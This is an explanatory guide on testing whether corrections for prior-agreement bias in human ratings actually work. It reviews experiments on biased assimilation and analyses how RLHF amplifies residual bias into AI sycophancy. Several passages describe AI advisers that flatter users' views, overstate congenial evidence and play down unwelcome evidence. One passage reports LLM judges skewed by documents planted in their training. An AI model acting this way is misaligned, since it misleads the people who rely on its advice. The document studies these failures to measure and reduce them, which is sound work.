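# How to check that a correction for prior-agreement bias has worked

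## Why agreement bias must be measured again after it has been corrected

People tend to rate advice more highly when its conclusion matches what they already believed. Psychologists have studied this tendency for decades, under names such as "biased assimilation" and "the prior belief effect". It is a problem for AI developers because they use human ratings both to test how well a system advises and to train it to advise better. If the ratings partly reflect agreement, the test overstates how good the system's advice is, and the training makes the system more likely to agree with people.

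The *prior-agreement effect* is the extra rating or acceptance that advice gets over equally good advice because it agrees with the evaluator's earlier view. A *correction* is any method that aims to remove this effect from the ratings. The effect that remains after correction is the *residual effect*, Δ, which is negative if the correction went too far. Δ has to be measured because it can't be determined from the correction's design alone.

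In an invented example, a city is considering a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours, and asks an AI adviser for written briefs. A panel of evaluators, half for the charge and half against it, rates each brief from 1 to 7. Two of the briefs are equally well argued and rest on the same survey of 2,000 drivers, but one recommends the charge and the other recommends against it. An evaluator who opposes the charge notices that the survey in the first brief left out delivery drivers and gives that brief a 3. She passes over the same gap in the second brief and gives it a 5. For her the second brief is *congenial* advice, because its conclusion agrees with her earlier view, and the first is *uncongenial*. The two-point difference is the prior-agreement effect for this evaluator and this pair of briefs. She need not be dishonest, since the flaw is real, but she looked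 for it only in the brief she disagreed with.

### What the experiments found

The best-known demonstration, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), has almost the same form. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, 24 supporters and 24 opponents. Each student read two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding the opposite, and the researchers varied which research method went with which finding. The students rated how well each study had been done on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the pro-deterrence study 1.5 and the other −1.6, while opponents gave the pro-deterrence study −2.1 and the other −0.3. Opponents rated even the study on their own side slightly negatively, so their bias shows only in the difference between their two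 ratings.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the design online with 118 people. The gap in quality ratings was 3.2 points among supporters and 2.8 among opponents, compared with 3.1 and 1.8 in the original. They dispute the 1979 paper's further claim that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart. The original experiment had no control condition, and when Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, both sides moved in the direction of the evidence. This doesn't affect the finding about ratings, which are what a developer collects, because a person can learn something from a study and still rate it low.

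Scientific training does not remove agreement bias. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, ran one experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences and another with practising scientists on opposite sides of the controversy over extrasensory perception. Both groups judged research reports to be better when the reports agreed with their beliefs, and among the students the size of the difference depended on how strong the belief was. According to the blogger Ersby (2013), in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, Koehler sent a report of a hypothetical telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom about 74 and 39 replied. He varied the result and the quality of the methods separately, to distinguish a preference for careful work from a preference for a welcome result. The sceptics favoured their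 own side somewhat more than the parapsychologists did, though the evidence for that difference is weak (p below 0.10).

A conference poster by Doebel and Hassani (2023), *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, provides similar evidence. Prior beliefs swayed the psychological scientists more than the undergraduates, yet only the scientists (graduate students and faculty members) recognised weak experimental results as weak. The same people can evidently judge quality better and show a larger agreement effect, so a tester cannot infer one from the other.

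The best single source on the general size of the effect is *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of 51 American experiments with over 18,000 participants. All the experiments used texts that were as alike as possible, except that one suited the reader's politics and the other conflicted with them. The average effect was a correlation of 0.245, or about half a standard deviation for two equal groups, and it was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). Ditto and colleagues also warn that, in any test of this kind, a reader with good grounds for a belief may reasonably doubt a study that contradicts it. Experimenters can make this explanation of the effect less plausible by matching the texts closely and asking about quality rather than the conclusion, but they can seldom rule it out.

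More recent experiments compare the effect of prior agreement with the effect of argument quality. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann asked people how strongly they believed eight political claims and then had them rate one argument about each. Good arguments scored higher than bad ones, and arguments on the reader's own side scored higher than arguments on the other. Hedrih (2025) reports in a news article, *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, that the belief effect was roughly three times the quality effect. Deans-Browne and Singmann conclude more cautiously in their abstract that belief matters at least as much as quality. The ratio should not be given much weight in any case, because it depends on how bad the experimenters made their bad arguments.

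For each topic in their third experiment, they built a left-leaning and a right-leaning argument from essentially the same sentences, reordered and with opposite conclusions. People on each side gave a higher rating to the version whose conclusion matched their own position. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues also reported the belief effect in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (2024), with 152 participants and 75-word arguments of the same types.

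### How ratings become a training signal

Developers also train AI systems on such ratings, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this procedure as a cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are wrong.

People first compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train a *reward model*, a separate model that scores each answer, so that the gap between two scores predicts what share of people prefer one answer to the other. In the most common version, a gap of one point corresponds to about 73% of people choosing the higher-scoring answer. Suppose that 100 opponents of the congestion charge compare the two equally good briefs and 73 of them prefer the one that rejects the charge. The reward model will then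 score that brief about one point higher. The comparisons don't record why people chose as they did, so the score doesn't show whether a point came from agreement or from sound traffic analysis.

In the last stage, the developers adjust the adviser to produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The scores it learns from are its *training signal*, and the strength of the push towards high scores is the *optimisation pressure*, written β. Shapira and colleagues argue that this pressure can amplify a bias but does not create it. The bias comes from the reward, which picks it up from the people who made the comparisons. In their computational experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common, and such gaps shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. A residual effect too small to matter to someone reading a single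 rating may therefore still matter in training, and the margin for an acceptable effect has to depend on β.

### Corrections and how they fail

Testers have four main ways to correct the ratings:

- They can hide the conclusion, so that evaluators judge a brief's evidence and reasoning without learning what it recommends.
- They can balance the panel, with as many opponents as supporters, so that the two leanings offset each other in the average.
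- They can ask evaluators for their views beforehand and adjust each rating statistically for the stated prior.
- They can have opponents evaluate together and settle on a joint judgement.

Each of these is sensible, and each can fail without any outward sign.

One reason to measure again is that the bias probably has more than one source, and a correction may address only some of them. Edwards (1996) credits Lord, Ross and Lepper with the idea that people accept congenial arguments at face value and scrutinise the others. Singmann and co-authors (2025) propose that readers recall knowledge that supports a congenial argument and credit the argument with it. A correction that makes evaluators check both briefs equally hard would deal with the first source but do little about the second, because an opponent of the charge would still fill gaps in the congenial brief from memory. Hiding the conclusion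 might deal with both, but only if evaluators cannot guess it, and they could easily guess it from a brief that opens with asthma admissions near the ring road.

A well-meant correction may not work well. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments in which some participants were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider the opposite possibility. Considering the opposite corrected more, though a plain appeal to fairness is what most people would try first. Instructions can also fail with language models. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models acting as judges scored a bare assertion that matched their trained beliefs higher than a well-made counter-argument, even under explicit instructions to judge only the rhetoric.

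Balancing the panel removes agreement bias only if the two sides are equally biased. Averaged over both sides, the 1979 quality ratings still put the pro-deterrence study 0.65 points ahead, because the supporters' gap was much wider than the opponents'. The same calculation for Guess and Coppock's replication gives about 0.2. With samples that small, either figure could be due to chance. Still, Ditto and colleagues, who found the two sides equally biased across topics, expect that on a single issue, such as a congestion charge, one side may well show more bias, depending on whose core commitments are at stake.

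Balancing the panel has a second weakness, which appears when its preferences are used to train a reward model. People who ask an AI adviser for help often reveal their own position, by stating it or by how they phrase the question. Suppose that 73% of opponents prefer the brief against the charge and 73% of supporters prefer the brief for it. A panel with equal numbers of each will be evenly split between the briefs, but a reward model that can see each person's stance will learn to score a brief higher when it agrees with that person. Balancing the panel therefore removes the bias towards one policy but not the bias towards agreement.

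Adjusting for stated priors can correct too much for some people and too little for others. Suppose the prior-agreement effect in the congestion panel is 1.6 points among evaluators with strong views and 0.4 among those with weak views, and the two groups are equal in size. The testers subtract the average effect, 1.0, from every congenial rating. The average residual effect is now zero, but evaluators with strong views still favour their own side by 0.6 points, and those with weak views now favour the opposite side by 0.6, which is an *overcorrection*. This error is likely, since Koehler found that the effect varies with the strength of belief. The common worry that asking people for their beliefs first might itself provoke the bias seems minor, because the ratings did not change appreciably when Deans-Browne and Singmann reversed the order for half of their participants.

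A correction can also damage the evaluators' judgement of quality. In the extreme case, a panel gives every brief a 4. Its residual effect is exactly zero, but its ratings are worthless because it has lost *discrimination*, the amount by which an evaluator accepts right advice more often than wrong advice. Less extreme corrections can easily do milder damage. Deans-Browne and colleagues used arguments in which a sentence in the middle contradicted the conclusion, and hiding the conclusion from evaluators would stop them from catching that fault. Joint evaluation can lose information too. For a replication study on extrasensory perception, *The Transparent Psi Project* collected views on the study protocol from 12 proponents and 13 sceptics, with a rule that the process would end without consensus if four survey rounds did not produce one. If a panel on the congestion charge worked like that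 and testers dropped the briefs on which it never agreed, they would lose many of the briefs on which agreement bias is strongest, and the remaining briefs would underestimate the bias across the full set.

### Why policy advice is hard to check

The testers cannot look up which brief was right, which makes the correction harder to check. Shapira and colleagues contrast human preferences with settings where a reward can track correctness directly, such as computer code that must pass its tests or a mathematical proof that a program can verify. Policy advice has no such check. Suppose the city adopts the charge and traffic in the centre falls by 12% in a year (an invented figure), but fuel prices rise and a new rail line opens in the same year. To measure the charge's effect, we would have to observe the same city in the same year without it, which is impossible. If the city rejects the charge,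 the advice to adopt it is never tested.

The missing alternative makes the ratings ambiguous whether or not they show a gap. If supporters rate the brief for the charge above the brief against it, they may be biased, or it may be the better brief. A correction that closes this gap may have removed the bias, or it may have stopped the evaluators from telling good briefs from bad. Some of the disagreement is also about values, such as how much cleaner air is worth against a shopkeeper's lost trade, and no outcome would prove either side wrong on those points.

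The way round this is to test the evaluators and the correction on material where the testers do know something for certain, and to carry the result over to the briefs where they do not. In order, the steps are:

1. Define the effect exactly, from the rates at which evaluators accept right and wrong advice when it is congenial and when it is uncongenial, and measure it with and without the correction.
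2. Fix the *margin*, the largest residual effect acceptable as harmless, before collecting any data. If the ratings will train a model, set it with the optimisation pressure in mind.
3. Test with known-answer items, questions whose correct answers the testers have and the evaluators do not.
4. Test with later-resolved items, questions that are open when evaluators rate the advice and that events or data settle afterwards.
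5. Plant errors in congenial and uncongenial advice, and compare how often evaluators find them.
6. Test the test itself, with placebo stances that should have no bearing on a rating and with a known amount of bias added on purpose.
7. Collect enough ratings to show that Δ lies inside the margin, since a small sample that detects no bias proves very little.
8. Run the competing corrections on the same items and compare what each leaves behind, in bias and in discrimination.
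9. Train the model, then repeat the check on the advice it now gives.

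## Defining the effect to be measured

To check a correction, testers need a definition of the prior-agreement effect that they can compute from data. The simplest definition is based on how often evaluators accept advice, and it requires questions whose answers the testers know. In the invented congestion example, the briefs could cover charges that other cities have already introduced. One brief claims that buses ran faster afterwards, another that shops in the centre lost customers, and the testers have records showing whether each claim is true. Each evaluator reads a brief and accepts or rejects its claim.

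Every brief is either right or wrong, and either congenial or uncongenial to the person reading it. That gives four acceptance rates:

- CR, the share of congenial right briefs that evaluators accept
- CW, the share of congenial wrong briefs that they accept
- UR, the share of uncongenial right briefs that they accept
- UW, the share of uncongenial wrong briefs that they accept

The agreement effect is CR − UR for right advice and CW − UW for wrong advice. Each difference compares advice of equal quality, so whatever remains of it after a correction is the residual effect Δ. Discrimination between right and wrong advice is CR − CW for congenial advice and UR − UW for uncongenial advice.

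Testers should keep the two agreement effects separate because they cause different errors. The effect on right advice leads evaluators to reject sound briefs they disagree with, while the effect on wrong advice leads them to accept mistakes they agree with. The table gives invented rates for one panel with no correction and with each of three corrections.

| | No correction | Correction A | Correction B | Correction C |
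|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial right (CR) | 90% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Congenial wrong (CW) | 60% | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| Uncongenial right (UR) | 70% | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| Uncongenial wrong (UW) | 20% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Agreement effect, right advice | +20 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Agreement effect, wrong advice | +40 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Discrimination, congenial advice | 30 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Discrimination, uncongenial advice | 50 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
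| Average accuracy | 70% | 70% | 50% | 70% |

Correction A works. Correction B removes the agreement effect too, but it destroys discrimination. Correction C is an overcorrection.

Without a correction, the panel discriminates better on uncongenial advice (50 points) than on congenial advice (30 points), as one would expect of people who mainly check the advice they dislike. The agreement effects for right and wrong advice differ by the same amount as the two discriminations, because (CR − UR) − (CW − UW) = (CR − CW) − (UR − UW). Evaluators therefore discriminate equally well on congenial and uncongenial advice exactly when the agreement effect is the same for right and wrong advice. Tests with planted errors use the same scheme, with hits and false alarms in place of acceptances.

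### Ratings and paired comparisons

Many panels give ratings instead of accepting or rejecting. For these, the equivalent definition is a simple model of what goes into a rating:

rating = quality + Δ × agreement + rater effect

Agreement is 1 if the brief supports the evaluator's prior view and 0 if it does not. The rater effect is how generously the evaluator rates every brief. The testers usually don't know a brief's quality, but they can still find Δ, the effect of agreement on the rating, if supporters and opponents both rate the same two briefs.

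Suppose a supporter of the charge rates the brief for it 6 and the brief against it 5, while an opponent rates the brief for it 3 and the brief against it 5. Let d be the amount by which the brief for the charge is better, and Δ the amount that prior agreement adds to the difference between a rater's two scores. The supporter rates the brief she agrees with 1 point higher, so d + Δ = 1. The opponent rates the one he agrees with 2 points higher, so −d + Δ = 2. Each difference comes from one person, so the rater effects cancel. Adding the two equations gives Δ = 1.5, and so d = −0.5. The same calculation on the 1979 capital punishment ratings gives a Δ of 2.45 points on a scale from −8 to 8.

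If one side is more biased than the other, 1.5 is still the average of the two sides' effects. But the estimate of d is then unusable, because unequal bias and unequal quality produce the same pattern in these data.

The formula understates bias when raters are generous, because an evaluator who gives an uncongenial brief the top rating of 7 cannot rate the congenial one any higher. Testers should also estimate Δ separately for evaluators with strong views and those with weak views. The formula also depends on better briefs getting correspondingly better ratings. A correction that pushes every rating towards the middle breaks this relationship, and testers can detect that only by including briefs whose quality they have deliberately varied.

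In paired comparisons, evaluators choose the better of two answers. If the two are equally good, the chance that an evaluator prefers the congenial one is

1 / (1 + e^−Δ)

The chance that a reader prefers the congenial answer is 50% when Δ = 0, 52.5% when Δ = 0.1, and about 60% when Δ = 0.4. Testers can compute Δ from the share p who prefer the congenial answer, as the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)). When the answers may differ in quality, they can use supporters and opponents as before. If 80% of supporters prefer the brief for the charge and 60% of opponents prefer the brief against it (invented figures again), the log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, and Δ is their average, 0.90. A standard reward model scores answers on the same scale, so one that is given the reader's stance would add about 0.9 points to a brief's score if the brief agrees with that stance.

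Δ is measured in percentage points, scale points or log-odds, depending on what the evaluators did. These units do not convert at a fixed rate, so a tester who reports Δ has to name the unit.

### When a gap is reasonable

These formulas all treat a Δ of zero as the ideal. This is debatable, because a careful reasoner with good grounds for her views *should* often believe advice that agrees with them more than advice that doesn't.

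Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, multiplies the odds someone gave a claim beforehand by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, an evaluator whose views on transport questions are right 70% of the time might read a brief whose evidence favours its conclusion 3 to 1.

- If the brief is congenial, her prior odds are 7 to 3. Multiplying by 3 gives 21 to 3, so she should believe the brief with 87.5% confidence.
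- If it is uncongenial, her prior odds are 3 to 7. Multiplying by 3 gives 9 to 7, or about 56%.

A reader can be more confident in congenial briefs than in uncongenial ones with equally strong evidence without making a mistake. Suppose she reads 100 of each, and 70 of the congenial briefs are right but only 30 of the uncongenial ones. Evidence of a given strength appears in 60% of right briefs and 20% of wrong ones. Among the congenial briefs, 42 right and 6 wrong ones have this evidence, so she should be 87.5% confident in each. Among the uncongenial briefs, 18 right and 14 wrong ones have it, so she should be 56% confident, a gap of 31 percentage points. If she ignored her own views, she would be 75% confident in every brief with this evidence, which is too low for the congenial briefs and too high for the uncongenial ones.

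The gap can also show up in acceptance rates. With weaker evidence of 1.5 to 1, she should believe the congenial brief with 78% confidence and the uncongenial one with 39%. If she accepts whatever is more likely right than wrong, she accepts the first and rejects the second. A tester who counts acceptances then records an agreement effect even though the reasoning was flawless.

### What a training signal should carry

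Zero effect of prior agreement is therefore the wrong target for a private belief. For a rating that will train a model, the better target is to reflect the 3 to 1 odds from the evidence and leave out the 7 to 3 prior odds.

In *Key Insight*, an essay on how to measure politically motivated reasoning, Kahan notes that Bayes' rule has people multiply their prior odds by the likelihood ratio but doesn't specify how to arrive at the ratio. He argues that someone who wants accurate beliefs should work it out by criteria that don't depend on her priors. If her priors alone determine the ratio, no evidence will change her mind, and if they partly determine it, she will still approach the truth, but more slowly.

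The composition of the panel is another reason not to reward agreement. On a yes-or-no question about the congestion charge, supporters and opponents cannot both be right 70% of the time. If half the panel is on each side, exactly half of it is right, so a brief's agreement with its evaluator is no evidence that the brief is correct. Each evaluator may have good reason to trust her own view, but the developer who pools the ratings has no reason to reward agreement.

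Priors in the ratings would also count twice. Suppose that training on such ratings leads the adviser to present 3 to 1 evidence as 7 to 1 whenever it agrees with the reader's view. A reader whose views are right 70% of the time then applies her own prior, reaches odds of 49 to 3, and believes the advice with 94% confidence when 87.5% was warranted. If the adviser also plays down unwelcome evidence, presenting 3 to 1 as 9 to 7, her confidence in the advice is about 36% instead of 56%, and she rejects advice that is more likely right than wrong.

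Research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may know more than their supervisors, starts from a similar ideal. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the best judge of a debate between AI systems as one who has neutral priors and doesn't know which side the untrusted system favours.

The strongest objection to correcting for prior agreement is that prior views often contain knowledge. If the evaluators are transport engineers and nine in ten of them doubt a claim, their doubt is evidence, and removing it would make the ratings worse. Prior views may also be their only way to catch some faults. An engineer would be right to suspect an unreported error in a brief that claims a 60% fall in traffic, even if the brief describes its survey flawlessly.

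This objection is sound, but testers can meet it without mixing the priors into the ratings. They can ask each evaluator for separate numbers for how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion and how likely the conclusion now seems. They can then test the gap in the first against zero and the gap in the second against the one Bayes' rule predicts. If the engineers' opinions are worth having, the developer can collect them separately and decide openly how much weight to give them. MacCoun (1998), who reviewed research on bias in the interpretation of scientific findings, similarly argued that some biased interpretations are defensible, as long as the conditions that justify them are explicit.

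Shapira and colleagues ask only that training not make a model more sycophantic than it already was, which is a weaker goal than removing agreement from the reward entirely. They derive the smallest change to the reward that achieves this, a penalty for agreement subtracted during training. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement in the model's answers. Because the standard is the starting model, a model that flattered people before training may go on flattering them just as much.

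### The dispute over bias and sound updating

Psychologists and political scientists have argued for decades over whether the gaps in their experiments show bias. Koehler accepted that the agreement effect he found among scientists might be defensible as good reasoning, but he also gave arguments against that defence.

In *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, Gerber and Green (1999) argue mathematically that people can reasonably find evidence unconvincing when it conflicts with what they already believe. They begin with a supervisor who has heard from a dozen co-workers that an employee does poor work. One more co-worker then praises him. The supervisor has no reason to think this report less reliable than the others, but she can reasonably find it unconvincing, because the most likely explanation is that this co-worker misjudged him or saw him on an unusually good day.

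Their model treats a belief as an estimate with a margin of uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an opponent of the charge expects it to cut traffic by 3% and a supporter expects 15%, each with a standard deviation of 4 points. A brief then cites a study that found a 15% cut, with the same standard deviation. Because the study is as precise as the opponent's prior, Bayes' rule moves her estimate halfway, to 9%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. She now sees about a 2% chance that the true cut is 15% or more, while the supporter sees a 50% chance. If someone asks whether the study was convincing, the opponent will say no and the supporter yes, although neither has reasoned badly and the opponent has moved 6 points towards the study's result.

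Gerber and Green model a biased reader as someone who discounts unwelcome evidence. If the opponent halves the 15%, she moves only to 5.25%. To tell biased readers from Bayesian ones, an experimenter has to compare people who are equally uncertain and trust the source equally, and check whether the evidence moves them by the same amount. Gerber and Green concluded that most studies presented as evidence of biased learning either fit the Bayesian model or were inconclusive.

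Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, made a similar criticism of the design that most of these experiments use, in which researchers keep a study's methods the same and switch its conclusion. The switch changes whether the reader welcomes the result, but it also changes other things that affect her reasoning, such as whether the result fits what she already believes. The gap in ratings therefore cannot show that the wish for a congenial conclusion caused it. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* likewise argues that the evidence on climate opinion fits equally well with people who want to be accurate but differ in what they find credible.

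Changes of belief are also hard to use as evidence of bias. Kahan points out that someone may fully credit a contrary study and still hold her position, with less confidence, because her prior was strong. She may also have taken the same argument into account already, in which case she is right to give it no further weight. Even opposite reactions to the same evidence need not show bias. Jern (2014) gives the example of two doctors who suspect different diseases, see the same high cholesterol result, and both become surer of their first diagnosis.

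The most direct reply to the Bayesian defence depends on what the experimenter asks. In *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, Celniker (2022) distinguishes judging a study's quality from forming an impression of its credibility and from changing one's beliefs in response. He argues that prior beliefs properly affect the last two, but that someone who wants the truth would not judge how well a study was done by whether it agrees with her politics. Critics of the meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues had claimed that even judgements of quality can properly reflect priors.

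Celniker tested this in four experiments with 4,010 participants. He randomly assigned people to rate a study's methods either before or after they learned its results, and used the blind ratings as an impartial benchmark. In every experiment, prior beliefs influenced ratings more among people who knew the results than among people with similar attitudes who rated blind. People marked down unwelcome studies more than they marked up welcome ones. In the journal version, *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto (2024) report that people's preferences and prior beliefs each biased the ratings independently.

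The separate effect of preferences is the hardest finding to explain with the Bayesian defence, because what someone hopes is true plays no part in Bayes' rule. The effect of prior beliefs is less decisive evidence against the defence. A reader who cannot inspect every step of a study may reasonably suspect its methods after seeing an implausible result, and that suspicion counts as bias under the blind benchmark. The defence weakens as evaluators see more of the method, so testers should show them as much of it as possible.

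Zahraei and colleagues tried to rule out this defence, using language models as judges. They trained a model on 1,002 documents praising a fictional doctor, then asked it to rate how persuasive statements about him were. Its score for the bare claim that he was smart rose from 1 to 6 out of 7, while its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. A second version, trained on 836 critical documents, showed the reverse. Since the doctor doesn't exist, the shift cannot come from a better grasp of the facts about him. Even if the documents count as evidence about him, the model was asked to rate persuasiveness, and the bare claim contains no argument.

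The dispute over the human experiments is still open. In the conference abstract *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola reports that scholars now mostly agree that a successful test would have to manipulate the motive itself, and argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly.

Testing a correction doesn't require settling the dispute over why evaluators favour advice they already agree with. The tester needs to know how much of that favour gets into the training signal, and a point of extra reward for agreement has the same effect in training whether it came from wishful thinking or from an honest prior. The dispute does affect how the question to evaluators should be worded. Asking how convincing a brief is invites them to use their priors, so part of any gap between their ratings of briefs they agree with and briefs they disagree with is legitimate. They have much less reason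 to use their priors when asked how well the evidence supports the conclusion, so a gap of zero is then a fair target.

### Why average accuracy and percentage removed mislead

Average accuracy alone does not reveal agreement bias. When the test has equal numbers of all four kinds of brief, the agreement effects cancel out, and average accuracy equals one half plus a quarter of the sum of the two discriminations. The panel in the table therefore scores 70% with no correction, with a correction that works, and with one that overcorrects.

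Comparing final accuracy can also hide the bias in real data. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 with the help of an AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time. They accepted wrong advice 81% of the time when it agreed with their first answer and 51% of the time when it did not. But their final accuracy was similar, at 61.3% when the adviser agreed with them and 58.7% when it disagreed. Their first answers were right about 60% of the time, so someone who accepted all advice that agreed with their first answer, without reading it, would have scored about 60% on those claims.

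The percentage of bias removed has different faults. It doesn't show how much bias remains in the ratings, which is what affects a model trained on them. A correction that removes 80% of an effect of 2 rating points leaves 0.4 points, while one that removes 50% of an effect of 0.3 points leaves 0.15. The percentage is also erratic when the original effect is small or poorly measured, because the tester is dividing by an uncertain number close to zero.

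How much of the effect a correction appears to remove depends on the unit. Suppose that before a correction, evaluators accept 95% of correct advice that agrees with their prior view and 85% of correct advice that contradicts it, and that afterward they accept 55% and 50%. In percentage points, the correction has halved the effect, from 10 to 5. In log-odds, it has removed 83% of the effect, from 1.21 to 0.20. Neither figure shows that the evaluators now reject nearly half of the correct advice they receive.

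## Deciding how large a remaining effect a training signal can carry

A correction is unlikely to remove the effect entirely, so testers need a margin, the largest remaining effect they will accept, and they should fix it before they collect any ratings. Suppose that after a correction, 54% of the congestion panel still prefer a brief that agrees with them to an equally good one that does not, which gives a Δ of 0.16 in log-odds. Testers who choose the margin after seeing this result can pick one that lets their correction pass. They also need the margin in advance to work out how many ratings to collect.

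If the ratings will be used to train a model, whether a remaining effect of 0.16 is small depends on how much training amplifies it. Such amplification is one explanation for the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025. Testers can use the analysis by Shapira and colleagues to calculate the amplification under idealised conditions.

### How training acts on a reward

Shapira and colleagues treat training as a search for the mix of answers with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, divided by the optimisation pressure β. A larger β therefore weakens the penalty. For each question, this problem has an exact solution:

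new probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this model, training makes high-scoring answers more frequent but adds no new ones.

Suppose an opponent of the congestion charge asks the adviser for a brief. Before training, half of the adviser's briefs recommend against the charge and half recommend it. The reward model scores briefs against the charge 1.0 and briefs for it 0.6 (invented numbers again). At β = 1 the weights are e^1.0 = 2.72 and e^0.6 = 1.82, so the share of briefs that agree with her rises from 50% to 60%. At β = 5 the same scores raise it to 88%.

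The main theorem gives the change in any feature of the answers, such as whether they agree with the reader:

change in frequency = Cov(feature, e^(β × reward)) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers, which is positive when answers with the feature tend to have above-average weights. In the example at β = 1, the covariance is 0.224 and Z is 2.27, which gives a change of 9.9 percentage points, as before. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

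change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting share of agreeing answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and non-agreeing answers. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost never agrees. Training therefore has little to amplify in a model that gives the same answer whatever the user believes.

When β is small, the change is approximately β × p(1 − p) × the *mean reward gap*, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of the others. In the example, this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 10 points, close to the exact answer. At β = 5, the approximation gives 50 points but the true change is 38, so it is reliable only when β is small.

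Developers can also use a reward model without any further training, through *best-of-N* selection, in which the model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that this changes a feature's frequency by N × Cov(feature, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. When N is 64, an answer at the 90th percentile outscores the other 63 only about once in 760 tries, but one at the 99th percentile does so about half the time. The result depends almost entirely on the top few percent of answers, so selection increases agreement if agreeing answers are more common there than overall.

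### From the panel's preferences to the reward gap

Training can only amplify a gap that the reward model has learned, so the next step is to connect that gap to the evaluators' choices. Only comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that does not can create the gap. Shapira and colleagues call these mixed pairs. They calculate the log-odds that people choose the agreeing answer in each mixed pair, then average across all such pairs. If people's choices fit the assumptions of the standard reward model, this *mixed-pair bias statistic* equals the mean reward gap.

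The statistic differs from Δ because Shapira and colleagues study questions on which the user is wrong, so the answer that disagrees is also the better one. Suppose evaluators value accuracy at 0.5 and agreement at 0.3 on such a question. The statistic is then −0.2, and training will make the model agree with the mistake less often, but the model would improve more if Δ were zero. A tester who only checks that the statistic is negative will miss this. When the two answers are equally good, the statistic equals Δ.

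The average has to be taken over log-odds, not win rates. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat the corrective ones 60% of the time, and the remaining 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds is −0.09, so weak training will reduce agreement. Conversely, a panel that prefers disagreement in most comparisons can still produce a training signal that rewards agreement.

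Real preferences seldom fit the standard reward model exactly, and the misfit alone can create a reward gap. Shapira and colleagues bound the error by ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average difference between the true and predicted preferences on mixed pairs, and all preferences lie between δ and 1 − δ. If preferences lie between 20% and 80% and the model is off by 2 percentage points on average, the bound is 0.125. Their theorem uses the bound to limit how far the reward gap can fall below the panel's bias, but the same inequality also limits how far the gap can exceed it. In this example, a panel with a Δ of zero could therefore produce a reward model with a gap of up to 0.125. Testers who have checked the ratings should also check the reward model that the developer fits to them.

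### Who asks and who rates

A rater may favour an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because it matches her own belief. In the second case, the bias should be worst when users rate answers to their own questions, since users with a misconception will reward answers that share it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that ratings collected this way produce more sycophantic models than ratings by independent people.

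*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence from three public collections of human comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, users of an open website vote on answers to their own questions. In HH-RLHF, collected by the AI company Anthropic, paid workers choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, annotators in five countries compare four answers at a time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade how far each answer endorsed the user's claim, then counted how often people preferred the more agreeable answer and how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

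| | More agreeable preferred | Equal | Less agreeable preferred | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

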